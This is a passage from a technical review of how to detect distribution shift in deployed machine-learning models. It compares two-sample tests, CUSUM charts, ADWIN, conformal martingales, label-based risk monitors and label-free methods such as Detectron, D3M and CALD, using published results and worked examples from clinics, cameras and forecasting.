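| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
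| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the softmax outputs worked best overall, although most of the shifts were not the label shifts for which Lipton and colleagues had designed the method. This is convenient because a deployed classifier already produces these outputs. Reducing them to predicted classes made them much less useful for detecting shifts. Noise or rotation can lower a classifier's confidence well before changing its predictions, and the predicted classes don't show that drop.

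The separate tests with a Bonferroni correction also did about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. Their simulated shifts rarely involved changes that only a joint test can find, such as the reversed relationship between age and blood pressure, so the result may not hold for tables of customer or patient data.

Detection rates varied widely between shifts. When every image was a zero and some were also distorted, the softmax test needed only 20 images to detect the shift every time. It detected the weakest noise 3% of the time with 100 images and 10% with 10,000. It detected the removal of images from one class 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Removing a tenth of the zeros from a set with ten equal classes is a small shift, because it lowers their share only from 10% to about 9.1%. The overall averages of 47% and 79% therefore depend on which shifts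 the researchers chose to simulate, and they don't predict how often a monitor would succeed in a particular hospital or shop.

The share of affected inputs matters as much as the strength of the change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the noise experiments on the same two datasets. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on individual pixels typically needed 50 images to detect the noise when it affected all of them, 200 when it affected half, and 10,000 when it affected a tenth. MMD needed 1,000 images even when all were noisy. When the researchers first projected the images down to 32 numbers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests needed 10,000 images to detect noise in all of them. The projection had apparently removed most of the signal, even though nobody had designed the noise to evade it.

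Two of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues found were real but harmless, including one in MNIST itself. Researchers routinely treat its standard training and test sets as random samples from the same distribution, but the tests detected a difference. Many of the images that the domain classifier found most distinctive were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to see by eye and did not appear to harm the digit classifier.

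The tests also reported a shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, when the reference images showed the objects from 0° to 175° and the new ones from 180° to 355°. They correctly reported no shift when the researchers mixed the angles at random. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the reference angles.

### When a domain classifier does better

A later study of medical images reversed the ranking. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs from a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained a model to grade the disease and found that its sensitivity, the share of cases needing referral that it detected, ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A clinic that served mainly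 one of these groups could therefore get much worse results than the overall figures.

They simulated such shifts by filling the recent batch with images from a single subgroup. They compared a domain classifier, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs, and a version of MMD whose kernel is a trained neural network.

The domain classifier did best overall. After training on 500 images from each distribution, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases, using test batches of 500. The output tests did equally well on the shifts towards other eye diseases, which probably changed the model's predictions, but they did worse on most other shifts. About 70% of the patients were Latin American. Only the domain classifier detected a shift to exclusively Latin American patients, and it needed about 2,000 training images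 to do so reliably.

A shift to female patients was the hardest to detect. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The domain classifier detected the shift 79% of the time, but only after training on 30,000 images. The other methods failed to detect it. Missing the shift would have done little harm, since the grading model was almost equally accurate for women and men.

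Part of the disagreement with *Failing Loudly* comes from how the studies count data. Rabanser and colleagues trained the domain classifier on half of the sample, so a sample of 100 images provided only 50 for training. Koch and colleagues supplied the training images separately. This difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because the classifier in *Failing Loudly* was still behind with 10,000 images. The studies also tested different shifts. A change in the mix of patients may barely alter the predictions, leaving little for a test on outputs to detect.

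How often the domain classifier detects a shift also depends on its network. Koch and colleagues tested a shift in image quality with 1,000 training images and test batches of 500. Their standard network detected the shift every time, while a network with only four convolutional layers detected it 18% of the time.

An operator's choice between output tests and a domain classifier depends on how soon they need an answer. Output tests require no training data from the deployment, so they can start with the first batch. To use a domain classifier, the operator must first collect hundreds or thousands of new images, but the images don't need diagnoses.

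### Batch size and delay

Larger batches detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. If the clinic sees 20 patients a day, it will collect 100 in five days and 440 in 22.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) examined this trade-off for drones, which may have to react within seconds. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. Their smallest model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. They then ran eight batch detectors from two open-source libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 shifted images.

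Detectors generally caught more shifts in larger windows, though some improved much more than others. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that adds up the gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, did well even with windows of 16 images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, caught few shifts in small windows. However, the detection rate is calculated only from shifted windows, so a detector that raised too many false alarms would also score well.

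Almansour and Tonguz measured how long each detector took to compute its answer, but not how long the window took to fill, which depends on the application. When data arrive slowly, filling the window will usually take most of the time. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs about a minute to fill a window of 64, and the clinic would need more than three days.

### Flagging single unusual inputs

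An **out-of-distribution detector** avoids the wait by judging each input as it arrives. It scores the input, for example by the model's confidence in its prediction, and flags it if the score falls beyond a threshold. Almansour and Tonguz tested six of these detectors on the same photographs. Most took less than a millisecond per image, but they separated old images from new ones only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At thresholds that caught 95% of the new images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the old ones.

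A detector of single inputs flags unusual inputs, whereas a batch test can detect a change in the mix of ordinary ones. If night-time photographs rise from 10% to 50% of a camera system's images, the distribution has shifted a long way, but a detector of single inputs should not flag them because the system has already seen thousands like them. Koch and colleagues chose batch tests because every image in their subgroup shifts resembled images in the reference data.

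Batch tests can miss a problem that affects only a few inputs, even when it matters to the patients involved. One corrupted scan among 500 changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 0.002, but an alarm requires a distance of about 0.086. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a small share of inputs is abnormal.

Detectors that score single inputs can also be used to test batches. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) score every input in a reference window and a recent window, then compare the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A hospital could then hold back an individual scan with an extreme score for a radiologist to review, and investigate the scanner if the overall distribution of scores had shifted.

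## How can a data stream be monitored without constant false alarms?

A batch test limits the chance of a false alarm in one comparison, but a deployed model needs checking for as long as it runs. If an operator runs independent daily tests at the 5% level for 30 days and the distribution doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of tests, so it helps only if that number is fixed in advance. It doesn't work for a monitor with no planned end date. With batches of 100, spreading a 5% false-alarm probability over a year of daily tests raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance needed for an alarm from 0.19 to 0.31.

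Tests that share data are not independent. Suppose the clinic tests its latest 100 patients for a shift whenever a new one arrives. Consecutive tests then share 99 patients, so if one raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. In simple experiments in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) found that such detectors raised false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the usual bound allows. Because the bound is so loose, the operator doesn't know the real false alarm rate, and a looser threshold would have detected more shifts.

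Researchers often judge stream monitors by their average time to false alarm and average detection delay, the terms used in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021). For a given method, a stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A **cumulative-sum chart**, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that would be too small to cause alarm individually. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The operator needs to know the normal mean and standard deviation of some quantity, and expresses each new value as y, the number of standard deviations above the mean. The chart then updates a running sum C:

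C_new = max(0, C_old + y − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum C exceeds a threshold h. At each step, the chart subtracts an allowance k, which lowers the sum on average while nothing has changed. k is usually half the size of the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low values cannot build up a deficit that would hide a later rise. A second sum tracks falls in the same way.

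*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, works through 15 simulated measurements whose mean is normally 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth measurement on, the mean is about 56.5. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative sum is 0.14 after the seventh measurement and rises with each one after that. It reaches 5.91 and raises an alarm at the twelfth measurement, the fifth since the shift. A Shewhart chart, which flags only single values more than three standard deviations from the mean, raises no alarm.

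The table gives the average number of measurements before each chart raises an alarm.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would cut the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from about 10 measurements to 8, but false alarms would come every 168 measurements instead of every 465.

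Evans and G'Sell apply the same idea to a classifier's predictions. Their example is dengue, a mosquito-borne disease whose prevalence can jump during an outbreak while its symptoms stay the same, which is a label shift. Their statistic is a running product instead of a sum. Each patient multiplies it by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that patient's data after the shift divided by the probability before it. Under label shift, this ratio depends only on a, the probability of disease that the existing model assigns to the patient:

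ratio = (π_new/π_old − (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)) × a + (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)

Here π_old and π_new are the shares of sick patients before and after the shift. In the clinic, where the share rises from 50% to 80%, the product is multiplied by 1.3 for each patient with the finding and by 0.55 for each patient without it. Whenever the product falls below 1, it restarts from 1.

With an alarm threshold of 100, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 1,700 patients, or one every 12 weeks at 20 patients a day. The clinic would detect the shift after about 55 patients, in less than three days. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would make false alarms ten times rarer and add only about 30 patients to the delay. The increase is small because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

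These figures assume that the clinic guessed the new prevalence correctly. An operator who can't guess it can average the statistic over a range of possible values, as Evans and G'Sell do.

### ADWIN

A CUSUM needs a known normal level and a target size of shift. **ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user doesn't have to guess how far back to look. It can watch any quantity with known limits, such as the model's confidence or, where labels arrive, its errors. For each new value, it does the following:

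1. It adds the value to a window of recent values.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. It compares the averages of the two parts at each split.
4. If any two averages differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the oldest values.
5. Otherwise it keeps the whole window, which therefore grows while the data are stable.

For values between 0 and 1, the basic version of the limit is

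ε = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and 500 values in each part, the averages must differ by 0.17. With 5,000 in each, a difference of 0.058 is enough. A rise in a model's error rate from 20% to 30% would usually escape the smaller window but not the larger one.

ADWIN's parameter δ bounds the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over the monitor's lifetime. *When to Retrain* (2026) tuned δ on a synthetic stream with an abrupt drift. At 0.002, ADWIN raised no false alarms before the drift, but at 0.001 it sometimes missed the drift entirely. The usable range was narrow, and finding it required knowing when the drift happened.

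### Betting that something has changed

A **conformal test martingale** can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The capital at any moment measures the evidence against that claim.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes how to place the bets. The monitor scores how strange each input is, for example by its distance from the nearest training example. It then computes a p-value, which is the share of inputs so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. Ties are broken at random. If the order of the data carries no information, the newest input is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A shift that brings in strange inputs makes low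 p-values more common.

One way to bet on low p-values is to multiply the capital by 0.5/√p each time. The average of this factor over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, a lower one increases it, and a p-value near 1 halves it. Suppose four inputs in a row have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04. The capital becomes

1 × 5 × 2.5 × 5 × 2.5 ≈ 156

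**Ville's inequality** states how unlikely this is without a change. For any threshold c greater than 1,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even when checking after every input for years. This is because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If gamblers who start with 1 and stop at 100 got there more than 1% of the time, their average capital would exceed 1.

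Ville's inequality sets the same limit on false alarms for all monitors with the same threshold, but it doesn't limit how long they take to detect a shift. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then gave monitors 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. With the threshold at 100, a monitor that scored each wine by its distance from the nearest training wine raised the alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Monitors that scored the models' prediction errors needed between 55 and 720, depending on the model and how they scored the errors.

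### Why the capital has to be renewed

The bets are fair on average, but a typical gambler still loses because a few enormous wins raise the average. With the factor 0.5/√p, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per input while nothing changes. After 100 such inputs, it is around four billionths of the original stake. The four low p-values that turned 1 into 156 would then raise it only to less than a millionth of that stake.

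Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, demonstrated this loss on 9,298 handwritten digits, using a more elaborate betting strategy. The capital grew to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ on the digits in their original order, which was not random. In a run on the same digits after shuffling, it fell to 0.014.

The conformal version of CUSUM avoids the problem by measuring the capital's growth from its lowest past value instead of from its starting value. It raises an alarm when the current capital is at least c times that lowest value. Its guarantee is weaker. The monitor will run for at least c inputs on average before a false alarm, but it may raise false alarms repeatedly if it runs for long enough. At 20 patients a day, the clinic would need a threshold of 10,000 to guarantee an average of 500 days before a false alarm.

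Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that an operator must choose between keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 100% and having a finite average time to false alarm. If the chance is below 100%, the monitor sometimes never raises a false alarm, which makes the average time infinite. A monitor with a finite average will therefore raise a false alarm eventually.

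For operators who want the stricter guarantee, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas split the initial stake among many gamblers who start at different times, so that whenever a shift happens, some have just started and have lost little. Ville's inequality still applies because the stakes add up to no more than 1. In simulations where the mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations, this cut the median detection delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest in the stream. They prove that the delay of an ordinary conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the shift, while the delay of their version grows only with the logarithm of that length.

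A slow monitor may also miss a shift entirely, because each p-value compares the newest input with all inputs so far, including those from after the shift. In some of the wine experiments, the capital stopped growing once red wines had become part of the normal mix. *Conformal Blindness*, a short paper from January 2026, identifies a more basic limit. It constructs drastic shifts that leave the p-values evenly spread, so the monitor has no pattern to bet on.

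### Changes that the operator expects

A low false alarm rate is of little use if the monitor keeps reporting changes that everyone already knew about. Cobb and Van Looveren argue that a practical detector should let the operator set how often it raises false alarms when nothing has changed, and specify which changes to ignore. They argue that it should also learn which differences to look for, since nobody knows in advance how the new data will differ.

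Suppose a model identifies skin lesions, and the mix of patients' ages varies through the day. The model can handle every age, but any batch from a single morning differs from the reference data. Likewise, a model that recognises animals receives dark images every night. A test for equal distributions would raise an alarm on every batch, so nobody could tell from the alarms that a camera had broken.

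One proposed solution is to give the detector a context variable, such as the patient's age or the time of day, and have it report only differences that the context can't explain. A shop with a weekly cycle could use the day of the week, so that the detector compares Saturday's orders with those of earlier Saturdays. This leaves less data for each comparison, and the detector misses real shifts in the context itself. If a clinic's patients became permanently older, a detector that used age as its context would not report the change.

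### When the order of the data matters

Ville's inequality applies to conformal martingales only if the data are **exchangeable**, meaning that every ordering of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but hourly temperatures are not, because a warm hour usually follows another warm hour, even in a stable climate. A monitor that reads temperatures in order will get a run of low p-values from the first heatwave and may raise an alarm.

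Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how badly this kind of monitoring can fail. They applied three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) to five public datasets covering weather, road traffic, electricity use and electrical transformers. A small adapter model corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. A conformal martingale tracked the forecast errors and raised an alarm when its capital reached 20, a threshold at which Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm at 5%. Han and Qu tested three versions of the system on every combination of model and dataset, with three random seeds each, for 135 runs of roughly 13,000 to 52,000 steps.

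All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each, whereas the inequality would allow only about seven runs to raise any on exchangeable data. When Han and Qu gave the same monitor independent synthetic scores, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm, so a coding error did not cause the alarms in the 135 runs.

Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct. Han and Qu called the streams "clean" only because they had not corrupted them, so the weather or traffic could still have shifted. But they also ran the whole system on simulated data with no drift, and all 60 runs raised alarms.

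These alarms did damage because the system responded to them automatically. On the weather data, the response amplified a brief disturbance in the adapter. With TimesFM 2.5, the final average squared error was between 2.6 and 3.1, compared with 0.36 when the adapter ran without the monitor.

In a follow-up study, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) identified overlapping forecasts as one cause of false alarms. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so the outcomes for two consecutive forecasts have 95 values in common. One freak value therefore affects 96 scores in a row, and the monitor bets on it repeatedly. With the factor 0.5/√p, one score with a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, but six such scores multiply it by 244. The researchers simulated forecasts with and without the overlap and changed nothing else. The capital reached the threshold in 58 or 59 of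 60 runs with the overlap, compared with two or three without it, which is within the limit set by Ville's inequality.

Han and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the alarms on real data. Han and Qu's monitor departed from the textbook design, for example by comparing each score with only the latest 250, but the textbook version also raised an alarm in all 180 runs that Han and colleagues replayed. The alarms also occurred without the adapter, when the monitor was given the errors of the uncorrected forecasting models, in all 45 runs.

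Using only every 96th score removes the overlap but not every kind of dependence. On the saved scores, this cut the share of sequences that raised an alarm from about 65% to about 4%. However, the electricity scores resembled those from exactly a week earlier, and the thinned monitor still raised alarms in 10 or 11 of 45 clean live runs.

Thinning also delays detection. When Han and colleagues added a sustained change to the data, the thinned monitor detected it in 43 of 45 runs, but the median delay was 405 or 501 steps, depending on how soon the outcomes became available. For hourly data, that is about 17 or 21 days.

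### What an alarm means

When the capital reaches 100, either the data were not exchangeable or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred. A distribution shift would make the data non-exchangeable, but so would a weekly cycle, a heatwave or overlapping outcomes.

The probability that a given alarm is false can be much higher than 1%. Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 such monitors, and 20 of them face a real shift and detect it. The other 980 monitor exchangeable data and may raise up to about ten false alarms, so as many as a third of all the alarms could be false.

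An operator can test a monitor before relying on it by running it on data from a past period when the model performed acceptably. Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alarms on such data alongside any claimed guarantees. If the monitor raises alarms on the historical data but not on a shuffled copy, it is reacting to the order of the data. The cause could be a cycle, persistence from one hour to the next, or a harmless shift.

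The alarm doesn't identify the type of shift, because different types can change the inputs in the same way, as they did in the clinic. Some martingales are designed to identify the type, but they need further assumptions or labels. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* therefore treats an alarm as a sign that something unusual has probably happened. It says the hospital should then look for the root cause and decide whether to correct anything.

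## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one?

Two-sample tests and conformal martingales raise alarms when the inputs change, whether or not the model has become less accurate. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than the operator is willing to tolerate:

R_new > R_ref + ε

R_ref is the expected loss on the distribution behind the reference data, R_new is the expected loss in deployment, and ε is the tolerated rise in expected loss. If the clinic counts every error equally and tolerates a rise of five percentage points, a shift is harmful when it raises the error rate from 20% to above 25%.

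By this definition, each of the three basic types of shift can be harmless or harmful. The table applies the five-point tolerance to the clinic and to the camera system that recognises pedestrians.

| Type | Harmless example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The share of patients with the finding rises from 60% to 78% (error 20% → 22.25%) | The share of night driving rises from 10% to 50% (error 7.5% → 17.5%) |
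| Label shift | The share of sick patients rises from 50% to 80% (error 20% → 14%) | The share of sick patients falls from 50% to 10% (error 20% → 28%) |
| Concept shift | Doctors widen the definition, so that 85% of patients with the finding count as sick instead of 75% (error 20% → 14%) | Doctors narrow it, so that only 40% do (error 20% → 41%) |

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones rather than covariate shifts from label shifts. In one example, the inputs of two classes form two clouds of points, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A model that separates the clouds stays accurate if they are far apart, but if they overlap, a change in class frequencies can raise or lower the error.

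Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the loss. Suppose the clinic considers a missed patient five times as bad as a false flag. The label shift in the table raises the share of missed patients from 5% to 8% and lowers the share of false flags from 15% to 6%. The loss per 100 patients therefore rises from 40 to 46, although the model makes fewer errors. The clinic's covariate shift increases the number of errors but lowers the loss to 33.

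### Measuring harm with labels

If labels arrive after deployment, the operator can compare the model's losses before and after. Both figures are only estimates, so Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two confidence bounds instead:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound on R_ref from labelled reference data.
2. As new labels arrive, update a lower bound on R_new. This bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so that repeated checking is safe.
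3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm over a harmless shift.

Suppose the clinic measured its 20% error on 1,000 labelled patients. The upper bound on that error is then about 22.5%, and the alarm sounds only if the lower bound exceeds 27.5%. The covariate shift, with an error of 22.25%, will probably never trigger it. If a second illness raises the error to 38%, the alarm will come after about 140 labelled patients on average, even with the tightest possible lower bound.

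A rise to 26% would exceed the clinic's tolerance, but the monitor would probably never report it. As new labels accumulated, the lower bound would settle near 26%, below the 27.5% threshold for reporting a shift. Only a larger reference sample would help. With 10,000 reference patients, the threshold would fall to about 25.8%.

The method requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it assumes nothing about the type of shift. It also works when labels arrive in delayed batches. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Moving the digit within the frame was the only distortion they applied that was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In a test on photographs, fog was consistently harmful only at the highest of three severities.

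### Detecting a recent rise in loss

When the deployment distribution keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the **running risk**, which is the average expected loss since monitoring began. A long period of low loss can hide a recent rise in loss from this average. If the clinic had already labelled 1,000 patients, with a model error rate of 20%, when the second illness appeared, it would need to label more than 700 others before the running average reached 27.5%.

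Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. They ask whether the expected loss has exceeded a fixed limit r at any time, and they bet against the claim that it hasn't. After each labelled case, the monitor updates its capital:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(z − r))

Here z is the loss on that case, between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases.

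With r = 25% and λ = 0.7, each wrong prediction multiplies the clinic's capital by 1.525 and each correct one multiplies it by 0.825. The average factor is exactly 1 if the model is wrong 25% of the time, and lower if it is wrong less often. By Ville's inequality, if the alarm is set to go off when the capital reaches 20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. At an error rate of 38%, the capital typically grows by about 4% per patient and reaches 20 after about 73 patients.

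This guarantee does not assume a particular type of shift or independent cases, but the method needs a label after every decision. A long quiet period can delay detection. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent cases, though they note that this makes false alarms more likely.

In one experiment, a land-use classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images was monitored on images from the following five years. The proposed method had the shortest detection delays of the methods with a false alarm guarantee. Simply comparing the average loss so far with the limit produced premature alarms.

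They also run a separate monitor for each of many decision thresholds, such as the confidence a class needs before the model lists it as a possible answer. If some thresholds still meet the limit, the operator may be able to switch to one of them. If none do, the model needs updating. The false alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever looks best.

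### Making a few labels go further

Labelling every case is often too expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most cases, then correct its bias with a few true labels. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated loss = A + (B − C)

where

- A is the average loss on the unlabelled cases, according to the second model's labels;
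- B is the average loss on the labelled cases, according to the true labels;
- C is the average loss on those same labelled cases, according to the second model's labels.

Suppose the clinic's model has an error rate of 30% on the unlabelled patients when measured against the second model's labels. On the labelled patients, its error rate is 28% against the second model's labels and 36% against the true labels. The second model's labels therefore understate the error by eight percentage points, and adding these to the 30% gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

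The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second model is. A bad second model only makes the estimate noisier, and the full method limits this noise by giving that model's labels less weight.

Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The false alarm guarantee requires a loss between 0 and 1, independent cases, and at least one true label at every step. The labelled and unlabelled cases at each step must also come from the same distribution, so a lender can't rely on labels from accepted applicants alone.

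In the experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, and the test that used only the true labels raised one at around step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

For a language model that answered increasingly difficult questions, the loss passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the unlabelled cases and around step 530 without them. The unlabelled cases therefore shortened the delay by 12% in this experiment, compared with 20% in the other. When GPT-4.1, a better model, served as the second model, the alarm came at around step 450. By default, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than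 many operators would accept.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no label-free estimate of accuracy works for every shift, also proposed one that often works. Their method, **average thresholded confidence**, has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled reference data.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of reference cases below it equals that error rate.
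3. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below the same threshold.

Suppose a model misreads 80 of 1,000 reference scans. The method sets the confidence threshold at 70% because the model's confidence is below 70% on exactly 80 of those scans. If its confidence is below 70% on 150 of 1,000 new scans, the estimated error rate is 15%. The 80 least confident predictions need not be the 80 wrong ones, because the method only matches the totals.

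On image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some of those methods required the model to be calibrated on the new data, which it seldom is after a shift. The new method assumes that the share of inputs below the old threshold still equals the error rate. If a new scanner makes the model confidently wrong, few scans will fall below the threshold and the estimated error will be too low. The method also gives no false alarm rate, so the operator has to decide how large a rise in estimated error is convincing.

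### Training a model to contradict itself

Other label-free methods test how strongly the training data support the model's predictions on new inputs. Suppose a camera system has learned only from daytime images. Any model that is right about those images will probably recognise a pedestrian in another clear daytime image, but two such models could give different answers in thick fog. The training data do not determine which answer is correct there, so the deployed model may well be wrong.

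Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called **Detectron**:

1. Collect a small batch of new inputs, possibly as few as ten.
2. Train another model of the same kind to be right on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. Being right about one more training case counts for more than contradicting the entire new batch.
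3. Train further models to contradict the deployed model on any new inputs where the earlier ones still agree with it.
4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one model contradicts the deployed one.
5. Repeat the process with unseen reference inputs, and raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new batch.

Detectron needs the original training data and must train several models for every batch. **D3M** (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*) avoids both by changing how the deployed model is built. The model's last layer outputs a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores, so the monitor can sample many alternative predictions.

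Before deployment, D3M takes many reference batches and records, for each one, the highest rate at which any set of alternative predictions disagrees with the model's main predictions. After deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's rate is above, for example, 90% of the reference rates.

The researchers compared D3M with other detectors on three harmful shifts. The table gives the share of 50-input batches on which each method raised an alarm.

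| Method | Heart disease records from different hospitals | Re-collected small photographs | Lymph node images from different hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The contradiction methods were much better on the photographs, where the shift was subtle. D3M's results on the heart disease records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

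All three shifts in the table were harmful, so it does not show whether the methods avoid raising alarms when a shift is harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested this on hospital records, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018, its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms on the data from those years. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, performance fell and all the detectors flagged the shift.

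Disagreement between models shows that the known data do not determine the answer, but not that the deployed model is wrong. The D3M paper tries to prove that, under certain conditions, disagreement and error rise together. The proof works in one direction. If the correct labels for given inputs have not changed and the deployed model's error has risen, a model that follows the true labelling rule will disagree with it more often than before.

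The other direction fails because it requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε now stands for the model's original error and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement. The disagreement rate therefore cannot rise by more than κ, and no real shift can satisfy the condition. The proof does not establish how often D3M will raise an alarm over a harmless shift.

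### CALD on 14 datasets

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic tables. They take a labelled table and some new rows as input and predict the new labels without further training. **CALD**, the detector that Nguyen and colleagues tested by swapping class labels, adapts the contradiction idea to these models:

1. Set aside a small group of labelled reference rows, called the anchor.
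2. Briefly train the model's final layers to be right on the anchor and to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchor.
4. Compare it with the losses from the same procedure on reference batches, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

A low loss is a warning because the two training goals interfere less on unfamiliar rows, so the anchor loss can fall. On familiar rows, the model is usually confident and right, and training it to contradict those predictions also damages its answers on the anchor, which keeps the anchor loss high.

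The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 rows. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The table averages their published results for CALD and four of the 15 methods they compared it with.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
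| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| The model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

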